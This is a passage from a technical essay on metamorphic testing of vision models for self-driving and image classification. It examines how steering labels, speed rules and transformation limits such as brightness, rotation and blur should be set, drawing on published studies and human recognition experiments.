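DeepTest's relation assumes that a small shift or rotation leaves the correct steering almost unchanged. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, assumed the opposite when they trained NVIDIA's DAVE-2. A network that sees only good driving does not learn to recover from its mistakes, so they added views from a car that was off the lane centre or turned away from the direction of the road. Two side cameras supplied some of these views. Software produced the rest by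 treating everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away.

Each of these images received a new steering label that would return the car to the right position and direction within two seconds. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a later account of the project, also describes pairing shifted images with commands that lead back to the lane centre.

How much should the angle change? Suppose a car is e = 0.5 metres from the centre of a straight lane and parallel to it, and the driver aims for the centre at a point L = 20 metres ahead. The car covers that distance in two seconds at 36 km/h. Driving along an arc of curvature κ moves it sideways by about κL²/2, so the arc it needs has

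κ = 2e / L² = 2 × 0.5 / 20² = 0.0025 per metre

which is a circle with a radius of 400 metres. If b is the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, the front wheels have to turn by an angle δ such that

tan δ = bκ

For a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, δ is about 0.4 degrees. If the steering wheel turns 15 degrees for every degree at the front wheels, the driver would turn it about 6 degrees.

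DeepTest's tolerance for Chauffeur at λ = 5 is about 35 times as large as this correction, or 9 times if the 0.06 is an RMSE. Even with the smaller tolerance, the car would have to be more than 4 metres off centre, and therefore out of its lane, for the correction to exceed it. The wrong assumption does little harm here, but only because the test is too coarse to distinguish a model that steers back from one that ignores the offset, and both would pass.

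A tester who wants to catch smaller errors does have to correct the label. With a tolerance of half a degree, a model that rightly steered back by 0.4 degrees and was also 0.2 degrees off in the same direction would fail. The tester can prevent this by adding the expected correction Δ_c to the recorded angle and allowing a tolerance τ around the result:

|f(T_c(x)) − (f*(x) + Δ_c)| ≤ τ

DeepTest's shifts need a different correction because they slide the whole picture. This is closer to turning the car than moving it sideways, because a turn moves everything in view by roughly the same amount, while a sideways move shifts nearby objects more than distant ones. In an image 640 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees of the scene, a shift of 100 pixels corresponds to a turn of about 10 degrees. A driver aiming for the same point 20 metres ahead would need to turn the wheels by about 2.7 degrees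 to compensate. That is most of the 3.4-degree tolerance, so a model that responded correctly but was already 1 degree off in the same direction would produce a false positive.

The shift could also mean that the camera turned in its mount while the car kept going straight, in which case the recorded angle would still be correct. The image is the same whether the car or the camera turned, so the tester has to decide which event the shift represents. For a model trained with a fixed camera, a turned car is the more natural reading, because such a model can tell where the car is heading from the position of the road in the picture.

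Rotation means different things in the two projects. Bojarski and colleagues turned the car left or right relative to the road, whereas Tian and colleagues rotated the image about its centre, as if the camera had tilted sideways. A small tilt does not change where the car is heading, so keeping the original steering angle is reasonable. With a large tilt, the near and distant parts of the road move in opposite directions across the image, and it becomes hard to tell which steering angle is correct.

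*Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) reports that NVIDIA's network performed best when trained on minimally altered images, and well with rotations of up to 5 degrees and 25-pixel shifts. With rotations of up to 30 degrees, larger shifts, large shadows and strong brightness changes, it did little better than a program that always predicted a steering angle of zero. Wrong steering labels on the rotated and shifted images could explain this, but so could the shadows and brightness changes.

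Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, excluded rotation and shear from their tests, arguing that such distortions can make it impossible even for a person to give a valid driving command. They kept shifts, and set the maximum strength of each transformation by increasing it until they could no longer understand the scene, then going back one level. This is a sensible way to exclude invalid images, but it does not show that the label is preserved, because a road shifted by 100 pixels is still easy to understand but requires different steering.

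### Mirrored roads

Mirroring is simpler because the correct change does not depend on distance or speed. If M(x) is the left-to-right mirror image of a road image x, then

f*(M(x)) = −f*(x)

Developers use this relation to get more training data. *Affordable Modular Autonomous Vehicle Development Platform* (2020), for example, describes flipping randomly selected images and negating their steering angles. For a test without recorded angles, the tester can require that

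|f(M(x)) + f(x)| ≤ τ

The mirror test catches an error that an invariance relation would miss. Suppose a model steers 1 degree too far to the left on every image. Brightening the image does not change the error, so the two outputs agree and the model passes. In the mirror test, the two steering angles should sum to 0, but they sum to 2 degrees. A model that always outputs "straight ahead" still passes the mirror test.

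The relation does not hold when the correct steering depends on which side is left and which is right, most obviously when the car must keep to one side of the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained a version of DAVE-2 to drive in the right-hand lane. Mirroring an image of a two-way road puts the car in the left-hand lane, where it would meet oncoming traffic. If the model steers towards the right-hand lane, it is driving as trained, but the mirror test counts this as a failure. The relation holds if the task is only to follow the current lane, whichever side it is on.

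Road markings can also be asymmetric. Where a solid line runs beside a dashed one, drivers on the dashed side may cross and drivers on the solid side may not, and mirroring swaps the two sides. This matters for a car about to overtake but not for one staying in its lane. On American divided highways, the left edge line is yellow and the right edge line is white, so mirroring produces an arrangement of colours that is probably absent from training data collected there. The correct angle is still −f*(x), but an error may show only that the image was unrealistic.

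At a junction, the road image may not determine the steering, because a driver turns left or right depending on the destination. If the model also receives a route instruction, the tester has to swap "left" and "right" in it when mirroring the image. A mirror test should exclude roundabouts, because mirrored traffic goes round them the wrong way. Bojarski and colleagues trained only on images recorded while the driver was staying in a lane, discarding lane changes and turns, and the same selection makes sense for a mirror test. The camera should also be on the car's centre line, because otherwise the mirrored view comes from a different position in the lane.

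### Rules about speed

*A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that accepts metamorphic relations written in ordinary English, including ones that give the direction in which speed should change. One example is "If a pedestrian appears on the roadside, then the ego-vehicle should slow down", where the ego-vehicle is the car under test. The tool identifies the object, the change to make (add, remove or replace) and the expected effect on the output. It then edits the image by pasting in an object cut from another photograph or by redrawing the scene with a generative network.

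If x₁ is the predicted speed for the source image and x₂ the speed for the follow-up image, the rule about the pedestrian becomes x₁ > x₂. A rule that the car should slow down by at least 30% becomes

(x₁ − x₂) / x₁ ≥ 0.30

Deng and colleagues applied seven rules to three networks, starting from 942 road images. Where the steering angle was supposed to stay the same, they let it change by up to 1.39 degrees at the wheels. The table shows the share of image pairs that violated each rule.

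| Change to the image | Required output | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian added at the roadside | lower speed | 55.3% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| Pedestrian added at the roadside | speed at least 30% lower | 97.9% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Pedestrian added, then moved closer | lower speed, then lower still | 71.3% | 34.3% | 22.1% |
| Speed limit sign added | lower speed | 57.4% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
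| Day changed to night | lower speed | 93.1% | 29.0% | 24.0% |
| Lane lines removed | same steering | 0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Buildings replaced with trees | same steering | 1.5% | 42.4% | 0% |

Passing the first rule proves very little, because any decrease in speed counts. A model that ignored the pedestrian and whose predicted speed varied at random would pass about half the time. When Deng and colleagues required a decrease of at least 10%, ResNet101's violation rate rose from 12.8% to 88.9%, so its predicted speed usually fell, but by too little to matter for the pedestrian's safety. A better test also requires the speed to fall again when the pedestrian is closer, because random variation would put the three speeds in the right order only one time in six.

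Requiring a larger decrease has the opposite problem, because no traffic law requires a car to lose 30% of its speed whenever someone stands by the road. This rule produced 1,540 of the 4,439 violations in the study, about a third. Even the weaker rules need preconditions to avoid false positives, because a speed limit sign requires a driver to slow down only if the car is exceeding the limit, and a stopped car cannot slow down.

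Deng and colleagues sampled 345 image pairs with VGG16's predictions and had 64 crowdworkers judge whether the predictions were reasonable. The workers rated each prediction they saw from 1 (pretty unreasonable) to 7 (pretty reasonable), without knowing whether it had violated a rule. Deng and colleagues excluded ratings from workers with less than a year's driving experience. For most rules, the median rating of the predictions that violated the rule was 6, so the raters found them reasonable. Only the night rule and the rule about buildings and trees had clearly lower ratings for violations, with averages of about 5 and 4. These ratings hardly support the paper's conclusion that the raters considered the violations potential errors.

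The sample is too small to settle the matter, since violations made up only about 5% of the sampled pairs for the pedestrian rules and 7% for the lane-line rule. The raters also agreed only moderately, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Still, the most direct reading is that many of the reported failures were false positives by ordinary drivers' standards, since passing a pedestrian on the pavement without braking, for example, is not necessarily bad driving.

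Rules that only require a lower speed also need a limit on how slowly the car may drive, because a car that stops on an empty road would satisfy them. Lambertenghi and colleagues counted a simulated drive as a failure if the car had not reached the end of the road within 200 seconds. In one of their two simulators, strongly saturated colours caused 27 failures in 50 drives, all because the car was too slow. Whether slowing down is a fault depends on the image. It is sensible when the driver can see less, but stronger colours do not hide the road.

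### From one image to a whole drive

The steering angle for one image matters only because it affects where the car goes. Ul Haq and colleagues tried to derive a tolerance for the angle from how far the car could safely drift. They set the limit of safe driving at about 1 metre from the lane centre, and assumed a speed of 30 km/h and a driver reaction time of 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate. The car travels 22.5 metres in that time, and they arrived at a tolerance of about 2.5 degrees.

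This figure fits a car that travels in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course, since 22.5 × tan 2.5° is 0.98 metres. If the front wheels themselves are held 2.5 degrees off, the car follows a curve and ends up about 4 metres away. For a steady error at the wheels, the largest tolerable angle in radians is approximately

δ = 2bd / (vt)²

where b is the wheelbase, d the permitted departure, v the speed and t the time before someone intervenes. With a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and the other numbers as before, this gives 0.6 degrees. At 60 km/h it gives 0.15 degrees, because doubling the speed cuts the tolerance to a quarter. A single tolerance for town streets and motorways is therefore hard to defend.

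An error on a single image is far less serious than a steady one. If a camera takes 20 images per second and the wheels are 13.7 degrees off for one of them, a car at 30 km/h moves less than a centimetre sideways and turns by about 2 degrees. Real wheels could not turn that far in a twentieth of a second. If the model steers correctly on the next few images, the car recovers. DeepTest's relation can therefore report a failure for an error that barely affects the drive, and can pass a steady error that takes the car off the road.

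To measure how often such verdicts are misleading, Ul Haq and colleagues compared offline and online testing on 90 simulated road scenarios. They tested Chauffeur and two other models from the competition, Autumn and Komanda. In offline testing, the model received a prepared sequence of images, which its steering did not affect. In online testing, also called closed-loop testing, the model steered a simulated car, so its steering changed the images it received next. A model failed the offline test if its mean steering error over the sequence reached 2.5 degrees, and failed the online test if the car strayed about 1 metre from the lane centre.

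| Model | Both tests pass | Only the online test fails | Only the offline test fails | Both tests fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Nearly all the disagreements were failures that the offline test missed. In one scenario the error never reached 1 degree on any image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre because the small errors accumulated. A model that is 1 degree too far left and then 1 degree too far right has the same mean absolute error as one that is always 1 degree too far left, but only the second drifts steadily out of its lane. Testers who can only work offline could also average the signed errors.

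These results do not show that a single large deviation is harmless, because the offline test used an average over the whole sequence. Lambertenghi and colleagues came closer to testing this when they altered every camera image during simulated drives in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, on ten roads at five strengths. When they drew black zigzag lines on the images, the car's side-to-side movement relative to the lane width rose from 2.8% to 17.4% in Udacity and from 2.5% to 5.6% in Donkey Car. The steering had clearly changed, but the car completed all 50 drives in each simulator. A test with a tight tolerance would have reported many failures here, but they would count as real only if the tester requires a smooth ride and not just a safe one.

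Closed-loop tests also have to define what counts as a failure, though they can use the car's position instead of an angle. Bojarski and colleagues built a simulator from recorded videos, shifting and turning each image to show what the camera would have seen if the network had been steering. When the car was more than 1 metre off centre, the simulator counted one human intervention and put the car back. They assumed that each intervention would take six seconds in reality and calculated the share of time the network drove by itself:

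autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 / elapsed seconds) × 100%

Ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90%. The score depends only on how far the car strays, so no one has to work out a correct steering angle for each shifted image.

Even when a test judges the car by its position, the transformation still has to be checked. Shifted images were among the most damaging in the tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, with the car completing only 20% of its drives in Udacity and 64% in Donkey Car. But even an ideal driver who relies on shifted images will end up in the wrong place. Sliding every image sideways by 50 pixels is equivalent to turning the camera by about 5 degrees. The driver who aims for the lane centre 20 metres ahead will then see it straight ahead only when the car is 20 × sin 5.2° = 1.8 metres off centre, so the driver will settle there. This would count as a failure under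 a 1-metre limit, although the driver responded correctly to every image. The drive shows that the system cannot cope with a misaligned camera, which may well be worth knowing, but not that the model misread the road.

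## Choosing limits for brightness, contrast, blur, rotation and scale

A transformation that preserves an image's label at low strength can make that label wrong at high strength, so testers set a range for the transformation parameter and reuse the source image's label only within that range. They can base the range on experiments that measure how well people recognise altered images, but most have set it in one of four other ways.

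| How the tester sets the range | What this justifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copying it from an earlier paper | Comparing the results with that paper's | Whether the range suits other images and another task |
| Adjusting it by eye | Keeping the labels of the images the tester looked at | The labels of all the other images |
| Using fixed severity levels | Comparing models on the same images | Whether labels survive the higher levels |
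| Measuring variation where the model will run | Treating the altered images as relevant to its use | Whether anyone could still label them |

### Copied and hand-set ranges

Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, adapted their ranges from an earlier paper. They tested BLIP and CLIP, two models that relate images to text, as possible components of a robot that collects rubbish under water. They altered 30 underwater photographs with six transformations, alone and in combination:

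- rotation by up to 5 degrees either way
- zoom by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3
- histogram equalisation, which strengthens contrast, with a clip limit of 1 to 2
- downsampling by a scale factor of 0.9 to 1
- horizontal shear with a coefficient of up to 0.15 either way
- horizontal shift by up to 3% either way.

Yousaf and colleagues argue that these changes imitate what happens to a moving underwater camera while keeping as much of the image's meaning as possible. They acknowledge that other bounds could change the results, and they do not report any human check of the labels.

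A range copied from one task may not preserve labels in another. Enlarging an image by a factor of 1.3 while keeping the frame the same size leaves only 59% (1/1.3²) of the original in view. A photograph of one large fish in the centre keeps its label. But BLIP had to list and count the animals, plants, objects and pieces of trash in each picture, and Yousaf and colleagues recorded a violation whenever a count changed. If the zoom pushes a bottle out of the frame, the correct count falls, so a model that counts correctly violates the relation. Scaling alone accounted for 38.1% of the violations their search found in BLIP, more than any other transformation or combination, and some of these may be false positives.

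Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021), in *Models of Computational Profiles to Study the Likelihood of DNN Metamorphic Test*, describe how to set a range by eye. They worked with Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small pictures of clothing, and considered shifts, scaling and rotation. They began with a deliberately wide range and then repeated four steps:

1. Choose a transformation and a subset of the images.
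2. Draw random parameter values from the current range and apply them.
3. Look at the results and judge whether any have lost their meaning or moved too far from the originals.
4. Narrow the range and start again.

They stopped once they had a lowest and a highest acceptable value, then gave every image transformed within that range the label of its source image. They do not state the bounds, so other testers cannot check or reuse them.

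A tester who checks only a sample of the images can easily miss a small share of bad ones. If 1% of images lose their label at the edge of the range and the tester looks at 50 images altered by that amount, the chance of seeing no bad image is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The tester also knows from the originals what each altered image is supposed to show, which makes the content easier to recognize.

The next step Merlo and colleagues took would make such mistakes more common in the final test set. They rotated the 60,000 training images until the network's output went from correct to incorrect, kept only the misclassified results, and analysed 9,920 of these. If 1% of the 60,000 images had lost their label and the network had changed its output on all of them, these 600 images would make up 6% of the final set. Merlo and colleagues speculate that a rotated T-shirt might look like a shirt. If people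 also see a shirt, the network's output is not a fault.

### ImageNet-C's five severity levels

With fixed severity levels, individual testers don't choose the limits themselves. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C partly to stop researchers from picking favourable settings. They applied 15 corruptions, including blur, noise, fog, brightness and contrast, to ImageNet's validation images at five severity levels each, producing 75 altered versions of the dataset.

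"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" uses several severity levels because real corruptions vary in intensity, and it describes the resulting range as "negligible to pulverizing". Its description of the design gives no rule for choosing the parameter value at each level and mentions no check that people could still name the objects at level 5. The levels mark increasing damage, so a tester should not treat them as limits within which the label holds.

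Hendrycks and Dietterich do recognise that fog often hides an object's class more than brightness does. To make the corruptions comparable, they divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five levels) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five levels)

Images that have lost their label still affect the result of this division. Suppose AlexNet makes 80 errors on 100 foggy images and a newer model makes 50, a ratio of 62.5%. If 20 of the images show nothing recognisable and both models get all 20 wrong, then they make 60 and 30 errors on the 80 images that people can still label, a ratio of 50%. The unrecognisable images make the newer model look closer to AlexNet than it is. They rarely change which of two models scores better, because every model is tested on the same images. ImageNet-C is therefore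 better for ranking models than for collecting individual failures.

Later researchers differ on whether to include the highest level. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representation of an image, omits level 5 because the damage often obscures the object and makes classification impractical. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) keeps all five levels. Both use the original 15 corruptions and the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning models.

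Omitting level 5 for every corruption is crude, because a photograph may still be clear with level 5 brightening but unclear with level 4 noise. A separate cut-off for each corruption would work better. *SwordBench* uses two kinds of noise at level 4 for its detailed tests, where accuracy fell consistently across models. That fall in accuracy doesn't establish that people can still see the object.

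Some testers use only one strength for each transformation. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) catalogued 50 techniques for altering or generating images and used them to test systems that search for similar pictures. They found that simulated weather was among the techniques that caused the most failures, but cautioned that milder or stronger settings might change the results. When each technique is tested at only one strength, the ranking depends partly on the strengths chosen, so fog will look more dangerous than blur if the tester sets fog high and blur low.

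### Rotations and shifts within fixed bounds

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 pixels for ImageNet). They chose these limits to keep the altered images visually similar to the originals, but acknowledged that visual similarity is extremely difficult to define precisely.

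They then tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, for a total of 775 per image. In the table's three "worst" columns, an image counts as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly at every setting they tried.

| Dataset | Unaltered images | One random combination | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
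| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 60.4% | 45.0% | 31.4% |

These drops could come from weak models or from labels that no longer hold. For MNIST, a further experiment suggests that the model was weak. Engstrom and colleagues retrained the network on rotated and shifted digits, each time using the worst of ten random alterations, and its accuracy on the worst combination of rotation and shift rose from 26% to 97%. If many rotated digits of one class had looked the same as digits of another, no network could have recovered the original labels so often. The result doesn't prove that people would agree with those labels, because the network was trained on them. The same training raised ImageNet accuracy only to 53%, so the cause of the drop for photographs remains unclear.

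Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether accuracy fell because rotation pushes parts of the image out of the frame. They trained new models on images with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. Accuracy on the worst combination was still only 6.6% for CIFAR-10 and 15.4% for ImageNet, so lost corners cannot be the main cause.

Merlo and colleagues cite this work as their reason for using shifts and rotations, but they set their own range. Other testers don't use 30 degrees either. Yousaf and colleagues allow 5 degrees, and *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* goes up to 90. Limits can reasonably differ somewhat between underwater scenes and small photographs of single objects, but none of these studies measured where people stop recognising the image.

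### Measured variation in the operating environment

A tester can also base limits on how much the images will vary when the model is in use. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* describes a rotation of 10 degrees as likely in practice because cameras and objects tilt, but gives no measurements. A tester could collect measurements by fitting a tilt sensor to a delivery van's camera for a month. If 99% of the readings were within 4 degrees of level, 4 degrees would be a well-supported limit for that van. A wrong output at 25 degrees might still be a true failure, but it would matter little for deliveries.

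Testers can also use measurements to decide how much each strength should count. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy when corruptions occur about as often as in the real world, yet their benchmark weights all five severity levels equally. With a month of tilt readings, a tester could weight small tilts more heavily than rare large ones.

The tester has to convert the measurement into the transformation's own parameter. Camera exposure is an example, because cameras compress bright values before storing them in an ordinary image file. With a typical compression curve, the stored value is proportional to the light raised to the power 1/2.2, so doubling the light multiplies the stored value by only about 1.37.

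A measured range does not guarantee that the label holds. A camera facing a low sun can record images in which the lane lines have disappeared, so a realistic range can include images that nobody can label. The tester needs one limit for what occurs and another for what people can still recognise, and should use the lower of the two.

### Why one parameter value affects images differently

The parameter measures how much the program changes the image, but the same change can be harmless in one image and destructive in another. Brightness is the clearest example. Its effect varies because ordinary image files cap pixel values at 255, which is called clipping. Suppose a road line has a grey value of 230 and the pale concrete beside it has a value of 180, a difference of 50.

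| Amount added | Concrete | Line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 230 | 50 |
| 60 | 240 | 255 | 15 |
| 80 | 255 | 255 | 0 |

Adding 80 erases the line on concrete, and neither a person nor a model can recover it from those pixels. On dark asphalt with a value of 70, the same addition gives 150 for the road and 255 for the line, which remains easy to see. DeepTest allowed brightness additions of up to 100, including some that erase this line on concrete but not on asphalt.

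The tester can work out the limit for each image. If a is the darker of the two values and k is the amount added, the difference disappears once

k ≥ 255 − a

That happens at 75 for the concrete road and at 185 for the asphalt road. To keep a difference of at least m, where m is no larger than the original difference, k must not exceed 255 − a − m. With m = 20, the limit for the concrete road is 55. The formula does not determine how large m has to be for people to see the line.

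Multiplying pixel values to raise contrast can lower it in bright areas, because the results are also capped at 255. With a factor of 1.2, a dark pair of values, 20 and 70, becomes 24 and 84, so the difference grows from 50 to 60. A bright pair, 180 and 230, becomes 216 and 255, so the difference shrinks from 50 to 39.

The limit for blur depends on the size of the important detail. Suppose a program replaces each pixel in a row with the average of the five pixels centred on it. A black gap two pixels wide between white strokes brightens from 0 to 153 out of 255 at its darkest point, because three of the five pixels are white. A gap eight pixels wide stays fully black in the middle. The same blur can therefore close the opening in a small digit but leave a large digit readable. The limit for shrinking also depends on size, since a sign 100 pixels wide remains readable at 70% of its size and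 a sign 12 pixels wide may not.

The source image may also start partway to the limit. If a digit already slants by 20 degrees, rotating it 30 degrees in the same direction tilts it by 50 degrees.

### Separate limits for each class

A tester should set a separate limit for each class, because classes differ in what distinguishes them from similar classes. A 0 keeps its label at any angle. The arrow on an "ahead only" sign is halfway to pointing right after a 45-degree turn, so the rotation limit for that class has to be well below 45 degrees. A "no entry" sign turned by 45 degrees looks odd but is still unmistakable, because no similar sign has a slanting bar.

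How much blur an image can take before people mislabel it depends on its class. People can recognise a stop sign by its colour and eight sides long after the word on it has become unreadable, but speed limit signs for 30 and 80 differ by only one digit. The limit for each class should therefore be set by when people start to confuse it with the class it resembles most. A single limit for the whole dataset has to be the smallest of the class limits, which means the other classes are tested with less blur than they could take.

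### Two safe changes can be unsafe together

Limits that are safe for single transformations may not be safe for combinations. In the earlier example, the road line has a value of 230 and the concrete 180. Suppose the tester has decided that it is safe to add up to 60 or to multiply by a factor as low as 0.5. Adding 60 leaves a difference of 15, because the line is clipped at 255, and halving leaves 25. If the program adds 60 and then halves the values, the difference falls to 7.5. If it halves them first and then adds 60, neither value reaches 255 and the difference is 25. The label may therefore be preserved in one order and not the other. Yousaf and colleagues always apply their six transformations in the same order and note that another order could produce different images.

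Their results also show that damage builds up when transformations are combined. When they chose transformations at random, a single one changed at least one of BLIP's counts in 37.8% of attempts, and all six together did so in 58.8%. They say all six together cause many violations because the combination significantly alters the meaning of the image. If that is right, many of these violations are false positives, even though every parameter was within its range.

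To avoid such images, Yousaf and colleagues ran a search with two aims, a large change in the model's output and a small total change to the image. They measured the total change as

Σ |cᵢ − nᵢ| / Lᵢ

where cᵢ is the chosen value of parameter i, nᵢ is the value that leaves the image as it was, and Lᵢ is the largest deviation that the range allows. A rotation of 3 degrees with a shift of 2% gives 3/5 + 2/3, or about 1.27. The search strongly favoured simple changes for BLIP, and 74.6% of its solutions used only one transformation. But a preference for small totals is not a limit, and the search can still return a heavily altered image if the output changes enough.

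Testers can use the same sum as a joint limit by rejecting any image for which it exceeds 1. This limit rules out the combination of 3 degrees and 2%. In the brightness example, adding 30 and multiplying by 0.75 uses half of each range and leaves a difference of about 34, which is safer than either change at full strength. A joint limit assumes that different kinds of damage add up in proportion, which is only roughly true.

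Another option is to limit how many transformations are combined. In *DeepEvolution*, a tool for testing image classifiers, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019) change contrast, brightness, blur, sharpness and noise one after another, then apply at most one geometric change (shift, scaling, shear or rotation), because combining several is more likely to produce images that would never occur in reality. This limit still allows brightness and contrast changes to be combined, which nearly erased the road line.

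A check on the final image covers every combination and order of transformations. Ben Braiek and Khomh reject an image if its structural similarity index, a score that compares its luminance, contrast and structure with those of the source image, falls below a tuned threshold. This catches damage that the individual ranges miss, provided that a low score indicates a lost label. It makes sense to combine this check with a cap, which keeps most bad images from being made.

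Any limit should apply to the total change from the source image. If a generator rotates its own output by 5 degrees six times in the same direction, every step stays within a 5-degree limit, but the final image is rotated 30 degrees from the source. Engstrom and colleagues point out a similar effect in one of their defences, which classifies several copies of the input, each rotated by up to 15 degrees more, and takes a vote. If the input is already rotated by 30 degrees, a copy may be classified at 45.

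### Where the model fails and where the label changes

Some testers search for the smallest change that makes a model fail. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* does this for rotations of up to 90 degrees and shears of up to 45 degrees, in steps of 5. A contextual bandit is a program that learns by trial which option brings the highest reward in each situation. Here it receives a description of the image, picks an angle, and gets a reward if the model's output on the transformed image differs from its output on the source image. A different output at 5 degrees brings 10,000 points, and each further step halves the reward, so the bandit learns to pick small angles that cause failures.

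The CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 96.6% of the unaltered test images correctly. Rotations of at least 10 degrees changed its output on more than 10% of the images. The paper defines a robustness boundary as the smallest change likely to cause a failure, and suggests that it can help developers write requirements for the model.

This boundary cannot serve as the limit for reusing labels, because it is found without using the true label. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the standard model classified 24.7% of images correctly at every rotation up to 30 degrees, while a model retrained on the worst of ten alterations did so for 81.8%. Both tests used the same images and true labels, so retraining changed the point at which the model failed but not the point at which the true label changes.

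As a transformation gets stronger, the model's output can change before or after people stop recognizing the image. Suppose a tester gradually blurs a sign that reads 80, and people can no longer read it from level 4 onward. If the model's output changes at level 2, that is a true failure. If it first changes at level 6, the search reports a false positive, because nobody can read the sign. Preferring small transformations makes true failures more likely but does not rule out false positives.

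Setting limits for each class from the classifier's failure rates would also be a mistake. In the bandit study, the classifier misclassified 69% of deer and 18% of cats when images were rotated by 30 degrees, and 55% of trucks and 5% of cars when they were sheared by 30 degrees. People can still easily recognize the deer and trucks in these images, so tight limits for those classes would remove the images that expose the model's weakness.

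Engstrom and colleagues found that the rotation angles that fool a classifier often do not form one continuous range, so a model may fail on an image at 8 degrees, succeed at 12 and fail again at 20. A tester who checks only the largest permitted angle can miss failures at smaller ones, and should try many angles inside the limit.

Testers can use ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich's second benchmark, without knowing exactly where the label changes. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph gradually moves, turns, brightens or changes size, and it compares a model's outputs on neighbouring frames. When the size changed, ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, gave different answers for 15.6% of neighbouring pairs, an average of between four and five changes over 30 steps. As an object steadily grows or shrinks, its true label should change at most once, when people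 stop recognising it, so most of these changes must involve a wrong output.

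## Deriving limits from experiments on human recognition

Testers can show people altered images to find out when they stop recognising them. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) did this for eight transformations in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. Their principle is that if a change does not affect a person's decision about an image, it should not affect the model's either. Their human-tolerated range covers the amounts of change that cause no significant drop in people's performance. Within that range, they require the model to perform as well as it does on unaltered images.

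### Measuring visible change

Hu and colleagues set the limit on the visible result of a transformation rather than on its parameter. The same parameter value can ruin one image and leave another clear, as with the road line on concrete and asphalt. Some transformations also have several parameters, and the effect of one depends on the values of the others.

Their measure, visual change or Δv, combines two existing formulas that compare an altered image with its original. The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) estimates whether a person could notice the change at all, and equals infinity if not. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's information a viewer can still get from the altered image:

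VIF(x, x′) = information a viewer can extract from x′ / information a viewer can extract from x

To calculate VIF, a program splits both images into patterns of different sizes, from coarse shapes to fine texture. It models the alteration as weakening each pattern and adding random noise. It also adds further noise to both images to represent the limits of human sight.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the image has patterns of only one size, and that their variance is 15 times that of the eye's own noise. The original then carries ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits of information per sample. If the alteration adds noise with four times the variance of the eye's, the total noise variance is five times the eye's and the altered image carries ½ log₂(1 + 15/5) = 1 bit, so VIF is 0.5. If the program doubles the contrast instead, the pattern's variance rises to 60 times that of the eye's noise, the image carries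 about 3 bits, and VIF is about 1.5. A value above 1 means the alteration has made the image clearer.

Hu and colleagues define visual change as

Δv(x, x′) = 0, if the change is invisible (VSNR = ∞) or improves the image (VIF > 1)

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′), otherwise

On a poster about the work, Hu and colleagues show a photograph with increasing amounts of artificial frost. At a Δv of 0.005 the frost is barely visible, at 0.71 it is heavy but reasonable, and at 0.96 people cannot recognise what the photograph shows.

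### Asking people whether they saw a car

Hu and colleagues chose their transformations from 50 in two public collections, one of them ImageNet-C. Using a checklist of computer-vision hazards, they kept the 45 that could imitate a real danger, such as an out-of-focus camera. They then kept the 31 whose strength could vary continuously, and from these picked eight that corresponded to different hazards.

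About 2,000 people took part on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of random noise that limits further processing in the brain, and the participant then chose "car" or "not car". The design follows *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), which compared people with three neural networks on twelve kinds of damaged image. For each transformation, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs and collected five answers per image. Across all transformations, this gave 40,000 answers on altered images and 40,000 on originals. No participant saw more than one version of the same photograph.

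The experiment needs people's answers on the original images because people make mistakes at this speed even when the image is clear. Comparing accuracy on the altered images with a perfect score would attribute those mistakes to the transformation too.

### Turning the answers into a limit

The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute Δv for every pair and sort the pairs into intervals of equal width between 0 and 1.
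2. Calculate the share of correct answers in each interval, and fit a smooth curve to reduce the influence of chance and outliers.
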